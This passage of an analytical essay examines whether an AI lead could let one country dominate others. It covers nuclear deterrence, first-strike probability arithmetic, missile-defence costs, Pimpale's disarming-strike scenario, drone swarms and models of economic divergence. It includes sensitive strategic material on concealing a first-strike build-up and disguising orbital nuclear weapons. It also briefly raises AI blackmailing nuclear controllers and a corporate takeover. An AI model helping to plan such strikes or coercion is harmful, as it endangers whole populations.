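Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a conclusion close to Fearon's after examining each part of a nuclear force. They consider submarines the hardest part to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of faint wakes. But underwater drones have short endurance and limited communications, and a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. His estimate is reassuring if research continues at its usual pace,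 but less so if AI could compress twenty years of research into a few. The United States also set a partial precedent by becoming rather good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War.

Mobile launchers are a more natural target for AI. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them for use as training data. AI only has to narrow the search area for each launcher enough that the attacker can cover what remains with nuclear warheads, although even a large arsenal has a limited number of those. Defenders can respond without good AI by hanging nets over roads, building dummy vehicles or driving faster.

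An attacker relying on missile defence has to stop whatever survives its first strike. Its interceptors would have less than thirty minutes to hit objects travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, and a decoy is often much cheaper than an interceptor. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. He thought it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but definitely not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

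He thought a cyberattack on command networks was the most plausible way to undermine retaliation. The American system has more than 150 components, including warning satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit, but an attacker might still disable the warning systems or interrupt orders from leaders to forces. A cyberattack might at least delay the response while the attacker hunted for launchers and submarines.

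In such an attack, the intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and discovery could start the war it hoped to win quickly. It also could not test its malware on the real network. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Fearon adds that disabled communications would probably come back, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

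Better processing of existing intelligence could be the hardest advance for a rival to notice. Rivals can see a country filling an ocean with sensors or building a missile shield. But if AI suddenly let the United States make much better use of data it already collects, Winter-Levy warned, other countries might not know that anything had changed. They would then start to adapt later, which could leave their deterrents vulnerable for dangerous periods.

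A defender can avoid part of this problem by taking precautions before any warning. A country that already moves its launchers at random and isolates its command networks has some protection against breakthroughs it never detects. So the case for lasting deterrence doesn't depend on rivals spotting every advance in time, provided they keep up precautions that may look excessive for years.

### What 300 targets would require

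Fearon gives no numbers, but a simple calculation, which is not his, shows how much a reliable disarming strike demands. Suppose the attacker must destroy 300 targets. Assume that the attacks are independent, meaning that success or failure against one target has no bearing on the others. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of destroying all 300 is p multiplied by itself 300 times. At 99% per target this gives

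0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An attacker who succeeds 99 times out of 100 against each target therefore has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 95%, the success rate against each target would have to be about 99.98%, or roughly one failure in 5,800 attempts.

The attacker could send two weapons at each target. If each had an independent 99% chance of destroying the target, only one target in 10,000 would survive both, and the chance of destroying every target would rise to 97%. The second weapon solves the problem of unreliable missiles but not of bad intelligence, because both warheads will miss if the target isn't where the attacker thinks it is.

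In a real strike, failures would often be connected. For example, a strike might work completely 99% of the time and fail completely the other 1%, when the defender launches on warning. Each target would still have a 99% chance of destruction, and an average of three would still survive, but the chance of destroying all 300 would be 99% instead of 5%. A successful cyberattack on a command network could help an attacker in this way because it would affect many weapons at once.

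Connected failures also limit the odds of success. If there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled the entire sensor network, better missiles can't raise the chance of success above 90%. And since nobody can rehearse the strike, the attacker can't reliably know whether that chance is 10% or 40%. The difficulty of estimating a hidden common failure supports Fearon's argument better than the multiplication does, because the 5% result depends heavily on failures being independent.

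The attacker's odds also improve greatly if it will accept some retaliation. Rodriguez raised the case of an attack that destroys 295 of 300 missiles. If failures are independent and each missile has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that no more than five survive is about 92%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a success rate of only about 99.1% per missile. The attacker can therefore tolerate a failure rate some fifty times higher than if no missile may survive.

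Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on whether any leader would accept five surviving missiles. Most academic theorists think a strike that leaves even 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons intact is pointless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Technology can't settle this disagreement, since it is about what a government would consider unacceptable. An attacker could tolerate even fewer surviving submarines, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads and a single one could do more damage than all five missiles.

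Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe an AI system's estimate of where all of China's weapons were. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. But those statements might not stop a president from considering such an estimate.

### What the argument does not cover

Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy. The table uses the same assumption of independence.

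| Number of targets | Chance of destroying all at 99% per target | Success per target needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 5% | 99.98% |

This is a problem for Fearon's main example, North Korea. It shows how far a small arsenal can protect a poor country today, but small arsenals would be the first to lose their value if AI improved targeting or missile defence. Fearon does require the weapons to be well protected, and an attacker would still have to consider what one surviving missile might do to Seoul. Still, AI could plausibly put North Korea's deterrent in doubt long before it threatened Russia's.

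The argument applies much less to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from them, or take marginal territory that a nuclear power cared little about. He compares this with Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground, but he is less definite about this than about nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an actor that could coerce all the others would have more power than any state in history, though not complete world domination.

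Many non-nuclear states rely on an ally's promise to retaliate for them. Fearon's auction suggests that this promise is weaker than a threat to retaliate in self-defence, because the ally has less at stake than the country under attack.

Fearon is also mainly concerned with invasion and coercion over vital interests. Pimpale's definition sets a lower bar, since an actor need only stop others from developing stronger technology. It might do so through many small cyberattacks and acts of sabotage, none serious enough to justify nuclear war. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND writes that there must be a threshold below which limited or ambiguous attacks carry little risk of a nuclear response. If AI allowed a state to hold back its rivals' AI programmes permanently with attacks below that threshold, the rivals' missiles might not help them, even if intact. A nuclear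 power that recognised the pattern could treat the whole campaign as a threat to its survival, but it would first have to identify the attacker.

Fearon also concedes that he is "not sure what could be done" if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, including its leaders. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. He considers mass mind control fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. But an attacker might only have to influence a few people, or mislead a president for an hour during a crisis. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't prevent the corporate takeover that Kokotajlo imagined, since whoever carried it out would control the arsenal.

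The attack could use conventional weapons. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, raises the possibility that ubiquitous sensors, AI and precise conventional missiles could together threaten mobile nuclear forces. The attacker could then avoid being the first to use a nuclear weapon, which might make the decision to attack easier. But finding the targets would be just as hard, and conventional missiles can't make up for poor information by covering a wide area. Pimpale answers Fearon more directly. He regards finding and destroying the weapons as engineering problems that a large enough AI-assisted programme could solve.

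### When leaders believe otherwise

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not agree with him. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers believe it can do or soon will. So fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible, as Patell and Guest also warned. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they seemed about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

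Mueller doesn't expect this to happen often. Leaders tend to avoid wars when the risks are clearly large, and the harm from a major war between great powers is obvious. China might also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Mueller worries more about sabotage and other small attacks, which look easy to carry out and deny but could escalate. Fearon also thinks a premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely. He sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears that the other is about to fire.

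The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe the resulting dilemma in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), also published by LawAI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, but if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it, whoever wins. Winter-Levy gave examples of the risks they might take. A country that fears for its launchers may drive them faster, and one that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers decide to fire. Both measures might help preserve the ability to retaliate, but they also raise the risk of accidents.

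Governments could reduce tensions by making more modest claims about what AGI will do for their armed forces. Mueller recommends this to the United States in particular, but he notes that the US government has fairly little influence over expectations. AI companies shape them much more, and they have strong incentives to encourage investment by promising a transformation.

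## The case that dominance is possible but needs a large, visible build-up

Pimpale accepts that nuclear retaliation protects the major powers today, but he thinks a big enough building programme, with AI doing most of the engineering, could remove that protection. His study of a disarming first strike is the most detailed public case for this view. Fearon doubted that anyone could trust such a strike to work, but Pimpale thinks it could be done with known technologies that have so far been too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. Building them would take years, and rivals could see much of the work.

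The analysis is qualitative because much of the relevant data is classified. It is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI progress continues at roughly the pace of recent years. In this scenario, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming in both the United States and China, and one country is well ahead of the other. The AI need not be superintelligent. If AI reached this level sooner, the programme could start sooner, but perhaps without the cheap reusable rockets that the cost estimates assume.

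Russia appears mostly as a target because it has no significant AI industry. He largely leaves out the smaller nuclear powers to save space. This is a serious gap, because complete world domination would mean disarming them too. Britain and France, for example, have promised under the NATO treaty to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, so China would have to worry about their submarines as well as America's.

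### Why cost matters so much

Pimpale uses the "cost-exchange ratio" to explain the problem. The ratio compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomic. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense.

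He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, because aerospace companies spend so much of their money on office work. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and the manufacturer has to recover that expense from a small number of sales.

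The company accounts he cites support a smaller saving. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, assembly and launch operations. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%.

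AI could save some of that money, because many engineers work in production and suppliers would also spend less on design. But much manufacturing knowledge isn't written down, and Pimpale considers the move from prototype to mass production the biggest technical uncertainty in his study.

### Striking first in peacetime

He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible. Most nuclear weapons are then at known positions, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. But it would also have to hit everything else before the defender could fire.

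Submarines close to the coast could do much of this with existing missiles. A missile on a low, flat trajectory could reach an inland target in about ten minutes, while leaders would probably need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. Pimpale takes much of this from a 2006 scenario by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in which the United States attacks 799 Russian targets with 2,890 warheads. To get enough submarines into position, the navy keeps some at sea late while their replacements leave on schedule, so Moscow would see only what looked like a few overdue submarines. Pimpale doubts that the scenario's bombers could prepare as discreetly, since Russian satellites photograph their bases.

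This part of the plan requires almost no new construction. Its warning signs would be unusual movements of submarines and aircraft in the months before the attack, and a rival that noticed them would go on alert and spoil the plan. He considers coordination the hardest part because one error or leak could be catastrophic.

Better missile guidance could make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. A warhead that lands within about 50 metres of a hardened silo can destroy it with a yield of 5 kilotons, and one that lands within 10–15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons. American warheads have usually been far larger, and a 1986 study estimated that an attack on American silos would kill 2 to 15 million people through fallout alone. Pimpale thinks very small warheads might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. Much of the improvement would be in software, so a rival might watch the test flights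 without learning how accurate the missiles had become.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

No single sensor could find every submarine, so Pimpale would combine several. Radar satellites might detect the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers could find submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Neither method works through sea ice. Underwater drones would then track each submarine.

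He thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could build this network in two to four years. A new type of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so the defender could not replace its fleet in time and would have to rely on decoys, deeper patrols and lower speeds. He concedes that Stefanick may be right that submarines would stay hidden if both sides had the same technology, but he expects a one-sided AI lead to change that.

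Some of this equipment would reveal more than the rest. Radar satellites have other uses, and the United States already plans to start launching a new constellation in 2028 to track moving vehicles. Satellites that scan the ocean with lasers would be useful mainly for finding submarines, so Pimpale thinks they would signal an intention to strike. Submarine crews would also notice drones that followed them. Soviet submarines used to lead their pursuers past friendly sensors or warships, which the Soviets called "delousing".

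Mobile launchers are an easier target. Russia and China use them for intercontinental missiles, but the United States does not. A constellation of radar satellites that could track trucks across a whole country could be built today without AI. But the defender could cover its patrol roads within weeks or months, using metal mesh to block radar and fabric to block cameras. The attacker might then launch satellites that detect exhaust gases seeping through the mesh, and the defender might seal the covered roads or run its launchers on electricity. By then, Pimpale points out, the defender would have replaced a cheap force that could hide almost anywhere with an expensive network of shelters.

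Even so, he expects many launchers to survive if the defender finishes this work. Mesh takes weeks to put up, while he assumes new satellites would take at least a year or two, so a defender that recognised the threat rather late could still protect its launchers, provided it also sent them out of their garrisons before the attack.

### Catching the missiles that survive

A first strike would probably miss some weapons, so Pimpale thinks the scheme is viable only with missile defence. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If failures are independent, firing four interceptors at one warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it. The full stock could engage 11 warheads this way, with only a 63% chance of stopping them all, and a single surviving submarine could launch dozens.

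He would add hundreds of ground-based missiles, each carrying tens of small interceptors, giving thousands of chances to hit a warhead. AI might reduce the price of each missile from $70 million to about $3 million. It would do much less to reduce the cost of the silos, which are about $21 million each, so he suggests grouping the missiles in batteries to share that cost. He thinks this layer could probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Rivals would be able to see the new launch sites from space.

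A second layer would orbit the Earth and attack missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads. Only nearby interceptors can respond in time, so more are needed when several missiles are launched from the same spot, as a submarine can do at about one a minute. Pimpale supposes that it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and therefore 100,000 to stop a salvo of ten. He estimates that placing all 100,000 in orbit would cost about $20 billion. In his later article he wrote of "tens of thousands" of interceptors.

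Official estimates for a similar system are far higher. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in space. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that a shield of this kind would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO sized the space layer to engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). This scenario is close to Pimpale's case of one missed submarine. The other official figures below come from the space industry publication Payload and from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

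| | CBO's estimate | Pimpale's AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles to stop in one salvo | 10 | 10 |
| Satellites in orbit | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Price of each satellite | $22 million | $100,000 |
| Launch price per kilogram | $500 | $100 |
| Total | $743 billion over 20 years | $20 billion for the first set |

Pimpale thus assumes about thirteen times as many satellites at less than a two-hundredth of the price. AI accounts for only part of the price difference. He starts from a 1988 estimate of roughly $1 million each, in today's money, for the interceptors in Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier American plan for interceptors in space, and expects AI and mass production to make them about ten times cheaper. But the 1988 estimate is already about 15 to 25 times lower than CBO's, and nobody ever built the system.

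His total is more plausible than the assumptions behind it. If AI made CBO's satellites ten times cheaper, 7,800 of them would cost about $17 billion before launch. With the threefold saving that the company accounts support, they would cost about $57 billion. A country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could afford either. At CBO's full price, however, Pimpale's 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion.

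The Pentagon doesn't yet know which price is realistic. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has complained that outside estimators "take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out" (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). But he also told Congress that the boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

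### How a rival could make the shield too small

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, calculates that defending against various threats would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so the owner would have to keep buying replacements. Pimpale's constellation would need 20,000 new interceptors every year.

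The size of the constellation depends heavily on how long the enemy's missile burns. In a simplified version of their model, an interceptor can reach targets within a distance of

v × (t − r),

where v is its speed, t is the missile's burn time and r is the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor. The area it covers grows with the square of that distance, so the number of interceptors required shrinks in the same proportion. This version ignores the size of the launch area.

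An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second and needs 30 seconds before release can reach 880 kilometres against a missile that burns for 250 seconds, about as long as Russia's old SS-18. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor can reach only 280 kilometres, and the constellation has to be about ten times larger. Stein and colleagues note that the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build a missile with a 100-second burn if it accepted a smaller payload.

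Faster interceptors would help, but they are much heavier. Releasing them sooner would also help. Stein and colleagues infer that CBO assumed a delay of about 15 seconds, which would leave practically no time for a human decision and might cause the system to attack a peaceful space launch. They conclude that Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures. But a rival would have to build fast-burning missiles and load them onto its submarines before the attack, so this response would only help if the rival started early.

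CBO's analysts also think their shield could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*. Pimpale agrees that no shield is likely to stop an intact arsenal. In his scenario, the attacker needs a shield only to stop the few dozen missiles that a first strike might miss. That is easier, but it depends on the earlier steps having worked.

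### Seeing the hardware without knowing its purpose

Nobody could overlook the full shield. Putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would take about 5,700 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket if each interceptor weighed a tonne, as Pimpale assumes. The constellation would be roughly ten times the size of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Early signs of the American programme are already public. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the US Space Force had signed 20 prototype agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion.

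Rivals could still disagree about what the shield was for, and a government that watched every launch could remain unsure whether it was seeing preparations for an attack. Interceptors that protect a country from North Korea could also protect it, if it struck another country first, from retaliation with the surviving weapons. When the United States deployed its THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, China protested strongly, although the South had an obvious reason to want protection from the North.

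Some of the other equipment could pass as civilian. Starlink satellites already cover most of the world, move large amounts of data and pick up weak signals. Pimpale says that to work as radar, they mainly need a powerful pulse to reflect off the target. SpaceX could build a transmitter for this into the next generation, or another source could send the pulse while Starlink detected the echoes. China might do the same with its planned Qianfan network.

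He also imagines a fake "space data centre" loaded with nuclear warheads. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, so the owner would have to keep them secret, but they could reach their targets with almost no warning. Stein and colleagues expect SpaceX to use its Starship rocket mostly for Starlink and for data centres in space, so by the 2030s another big computing satellite might attract little attention. Someone would still have to move the warheads to a launch site, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet for years.

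Under the secret version of the plan, the attacker would have to strike with little protection for its own cities, because a huge field of interceptors is far harder to disguise than sensors and orbital bombs. Pimpale suggests that orbital weapons might instead destroy a submarine within minutes of its first launch, and that jamming might stop orders from reaching the crew. But he thinks the submarine might still launch one or two missiles, each with up to eight warheads, and the crew might already have sealed orders like those on British submarines.

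His time estimates reflect this difference. He allows three to five years for the shield alone but two to five for the whole programme, so the two-year figure makes sense only if the attacker doesn't wait for a complete shield. A cautious government would need a build-up that others could hardly miss, while one willing to lose several cities could manage with less new equipment and give much less warning.

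### What the defender could do

A state that suspected an attack could send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and put its bombers on alert. These steps use forces it already has and would remove most of the benefit of attacking in peacetime. It could also build more missiles, submarines and silos. Pimpale thinks this would work in the short term, but that the state with better AI would eventually be able to defeat each new silo for less than it cost to build.

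The defender could instead try to reduce its rival's AI lead by cutting off chips, corrupting training data or sabotaging training runs. Sabotage need not be obvious. In 2024, according to unconfirmed reports that Pimpale cites, an intern at ByteDance secretly altered the code behind his colleagues' AI experiments for months, and attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. These methods have to be used early, though. Pimpale expects the United States and China each to make their own advanced chips by about 2030, so cutting off supplies might no longer be possible by the time his scenario begins.

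As a last resort, a state might threaten to set off "salted" nuclear bombs on its own territory. These bombs produce unusually long-lasting fallout, and no missile shield could stop it from drifting abroad. Pimpale doubts this would work well, because most of the fallout would land near the explosion and the state making the threat would suffer far more than its attacker.

He considers a treaty the best option for the weaker state, though perhaps a painful one. The leader would compare any offer with what it could demand a few years later from a stronger position. The weaker state might therefore have to give up natural resources, access to its markets or claims in space, even if the current gap looked small. To show it would keep its word, the leader could deposit missile designs or AI models that the weaker state would receive if the leader cheated. AI inspectors could examine secret sites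 and then have their memories erased.

Much of Pimpale's case depends on his claim that the side with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could devise new ones. This is plausible for software, since an attacker might update the programs that analyse satellite images as soon as its AI learned to recognise a new decoy. It is less convincing for hardware, because a defender can hang nets over a road far faster than anyone can launch a new satellite constellation. Many of the best defensive measures also need no AI. Pimpale himself writes that the ability to retaliate tends to be "much easier to maintain than proactive defense".

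A large AI lead therefore seems more likely to open temporary gaps in a rival's deterrent than to remove it permanently. One gap could be enough for a state prepared to attack immediately, but a state that wanted to win by threats alone would have to keep the gap open for as long as it wanted its rivals to obey, while they worked to close it.

### Autonomous drones as another route

Pimpale lists swarms of autonomous drones as a separate way to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They need much less specialised industry than a shield in space. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), Russia's V2U drone is built from off-the-shelf parts and can fly more than 50 kilometres and dive onto a target with about 3 kilograms of explosive, apparently without a human controller. At the time, most drones in Ukraine still needed human operators, but China was testing swarms with more autonomy.

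Cheap drones can already damage part of a nuclear force. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 of them to attack several Russian air bases at once and destroyed long-range bombers, as Srinivasan (2026) recounts in his newsletter. Similar drones might also hit mobile launchers in their garrisons. But they would do little harm to a hardened silo and none to a submerged submarine, so on their own they could not prevent nuclear retaliation. They would be more dangerous to countries without nuclear weapons, or to a government that didn't know one of its own companies had built a swarm.

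A drone factory could look much like any other electronics factory, so this build-up would be harder to recognise than thousands of rocket launches. But small drones have a short range, so the attacker would have to bring them close to their targets, and rivals might notice the shipments or storage sites. Drones are also easy to copy. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, observes that Ukraine's growing drone production did not bring a decisive strategic advantage, because Russia acquired a drone arsenal of its own.

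## The case that dominance would come through economic growth

A country might also come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else for long enough, without any decisive weapon. Tom Davidson explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It interests him because the country would not have to threaten anyone or break any international norm.

Sytsma (2026) presents a formal model of the idea in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND. The paper uses its title phrase for a kind of competition in which an early AI lead reinforces itself. Gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and without a large outside shock, the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. A country could have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly ahead, because the definition depends on whether the gap keeps widening rather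 than on its size. Sytsma says the advantage does not by itself let a country compel others, and he leaves open whether it would lead to military dominance.

### How fast two economies could grow apart

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the follower grows by 3% a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Years until it is twice as large | Years until it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
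| 5% | 36 | 120 |
| 8% | 15 | 49 |
| 13% | 7.5 | 25 |
| 30% | 3 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 3.5 |

Ordinary differences in growth rates are far too small to produce dominance. Sytsma's benchmark for an extreme outcome is a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The leader's starting share of world output also matters. The United States produces about a quarter, so to become ten times as large as everyone else combined, its economy would have to grow thirtyfold relative to theirs. If it grew 30% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, that would take about 15 years.

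Davidson expects such growth because AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labour. At present, a rich country can invest in machines but cannot manufacture workers. If it could, more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He admits that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

He illustrates the argument with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

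Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. Take one economy twice as large as another, with the two growing at 6% and 3% when the process begins. If those rates never changed, the larger economy would need more than fifty years to become ten times as big as the smaller one. On Davidson's equation it needs just under fifteen, and most of the divergence comes late. After ten years the gap is still only 3.5-fold. The equation can't hold for ever, since it eventually makes output infinite, but it shows how an unremarkable lead could turn into an overwhelming one within a few years.

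Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. If the other three-quarters of the world economy traded among themselves, they would outgrow an isolated America. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that much. For America alone he points to Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole, so the multiplication must apply to America's output relative to everyone else's.)

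### The feedback loop in RAND's model

Sytsma models when a leader's advantage over a follower would compound and when it would fade. The model tracks the quality of each side's AI, its deployment (how widely AI does productive work across the economy), and its hardware, such as chips, data centres and power. Better AI encourages deployment, which produces experience and data that improve the AI. Deployment also brings in income, some of which pays for more hardware.

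Let x be the leader's advantage in AI quality and z its advantage in deployment. The model measures both as logarithms of a ratio, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the equations (in simplified notation) are

change in x per year = ax + bz

change in z per year = cx + dz.

Here b is how much the AI improves through use, and c is how much better AI encourages deployment. The numbers a and d show what each gap does when left alone. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying. In that case the lead still compounds if

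bc > ad,

which means that the loop between quality and deployment is stronger than the forces of imitation. If a is positive, better AI directly speeds up the making of better AI, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead compounds for any values of the other numbers that Sytsma considers.

In one of his illustrative cases, the "scaling wall", a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The loop's score is 0.005 and imitation's is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, the "development flywheel", imitation is almost as fast, with a and d at −0.2, but b and c are both 0.9. The loop's score is 0.81 and imitation's is 0.04, and under his equations the gap then doubles about once a year.

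A hardware shortage would make the gap grow more slowly, because the leader can deploy only as much AI as its data centres can run. With Sytsma's other settings for the flywheel, the gap would double every four and a half years instead of every year. But the shortage can also protect the leader, an effect Sytsma calls a moat. If the leader reinvests enough of its extra income, its hardware grows faster than the follower can afford to match, even if the follower can freely copy the AI itself.

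### What the simulations depend on

He ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. Across all the runs, about 21% converged, 28% diverged without reaching a hundredfold income gap, and 51% reached it. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the rest took longer. According to a companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the fastest took three years.

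In this model, the length of the head start had almost no effect on whether a lead compounded, so a rival would learn little from it about whether the lead would last. About a fifth of the runs converged whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start did make divergence more severe. When investment responded quickly to profits, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

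The 51% should not be read as a probability. Sytsma let the number a vary evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so roughly five-eighths of the runs, or about 2,500, assumed from the start that better AI widens its own lead. Of those, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5%. The extreme outcome therefore nearly always needed an intelligence explosion, although the companion article says that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". The weaker claim that a lead can compound to some degree without an intelligence explosion still holds.

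The upper limit of 0.50 is also generous. Sytsma derived it from an estimate of how fast a leader with automated research would pull away each year, but the model multiplies that number by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster as the gap widens. At 0.50, this effect alone would turn a twofold lead in quality into a 256-fold lead in a little over four years.

A widening gap also doesn't prove that the follower is falling further behind in time, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. A country that stayed one year behind would catch up when the leader hit a limit, but the model has no limits. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. Davidson also expects followers to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless the leader has used its lead to seize something they can't copy. His example is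 the solar system's energy, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

### Will AI spread before the lead compounds?

Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is diffusion, the spread of a technology to people who didn't invent it. Japan and China grew fast in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had developed, and AI might spread the same way. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, already made models like it much easier for others to reproduce.

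Davidson also thinks that ordinary business would spread the benefits. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, whose workers would then build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would make America poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies might attempt this against authoritarian countries, or a small group might attempt it after seizing power in a coup.

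One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that the usual leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the secrets and no human spies could get inside. That may be right about research methods, but a competitor could still learn from the robots in Germany by buying them and taking them apart.

A single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, but it would have to acquire physical capital very quickly. Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else in that time, it would have to double its stock every month. He estimates about one doubling a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling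 seemed more plausible if the company had first gone through an intelligence explosion in software.

Other analysts doubt that leading in AI would bring much of an advantage, even before the technology spread. Andrew Lohn argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that superior AI must first produce a specific competitive advantage, and that someone then needs a plan to turn that advantage into victory while an adversary resists. He thinks bottlenecks elsewhere and countermeasures will limit the number of cases in which AI superiority is decisive, and that any superiority may be "too small and fleeting" to provide many. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, holds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have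 to apply it cost-effectively. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between America and China, of which the race to innovate is only one and the race to integrate AI into the economy is another.

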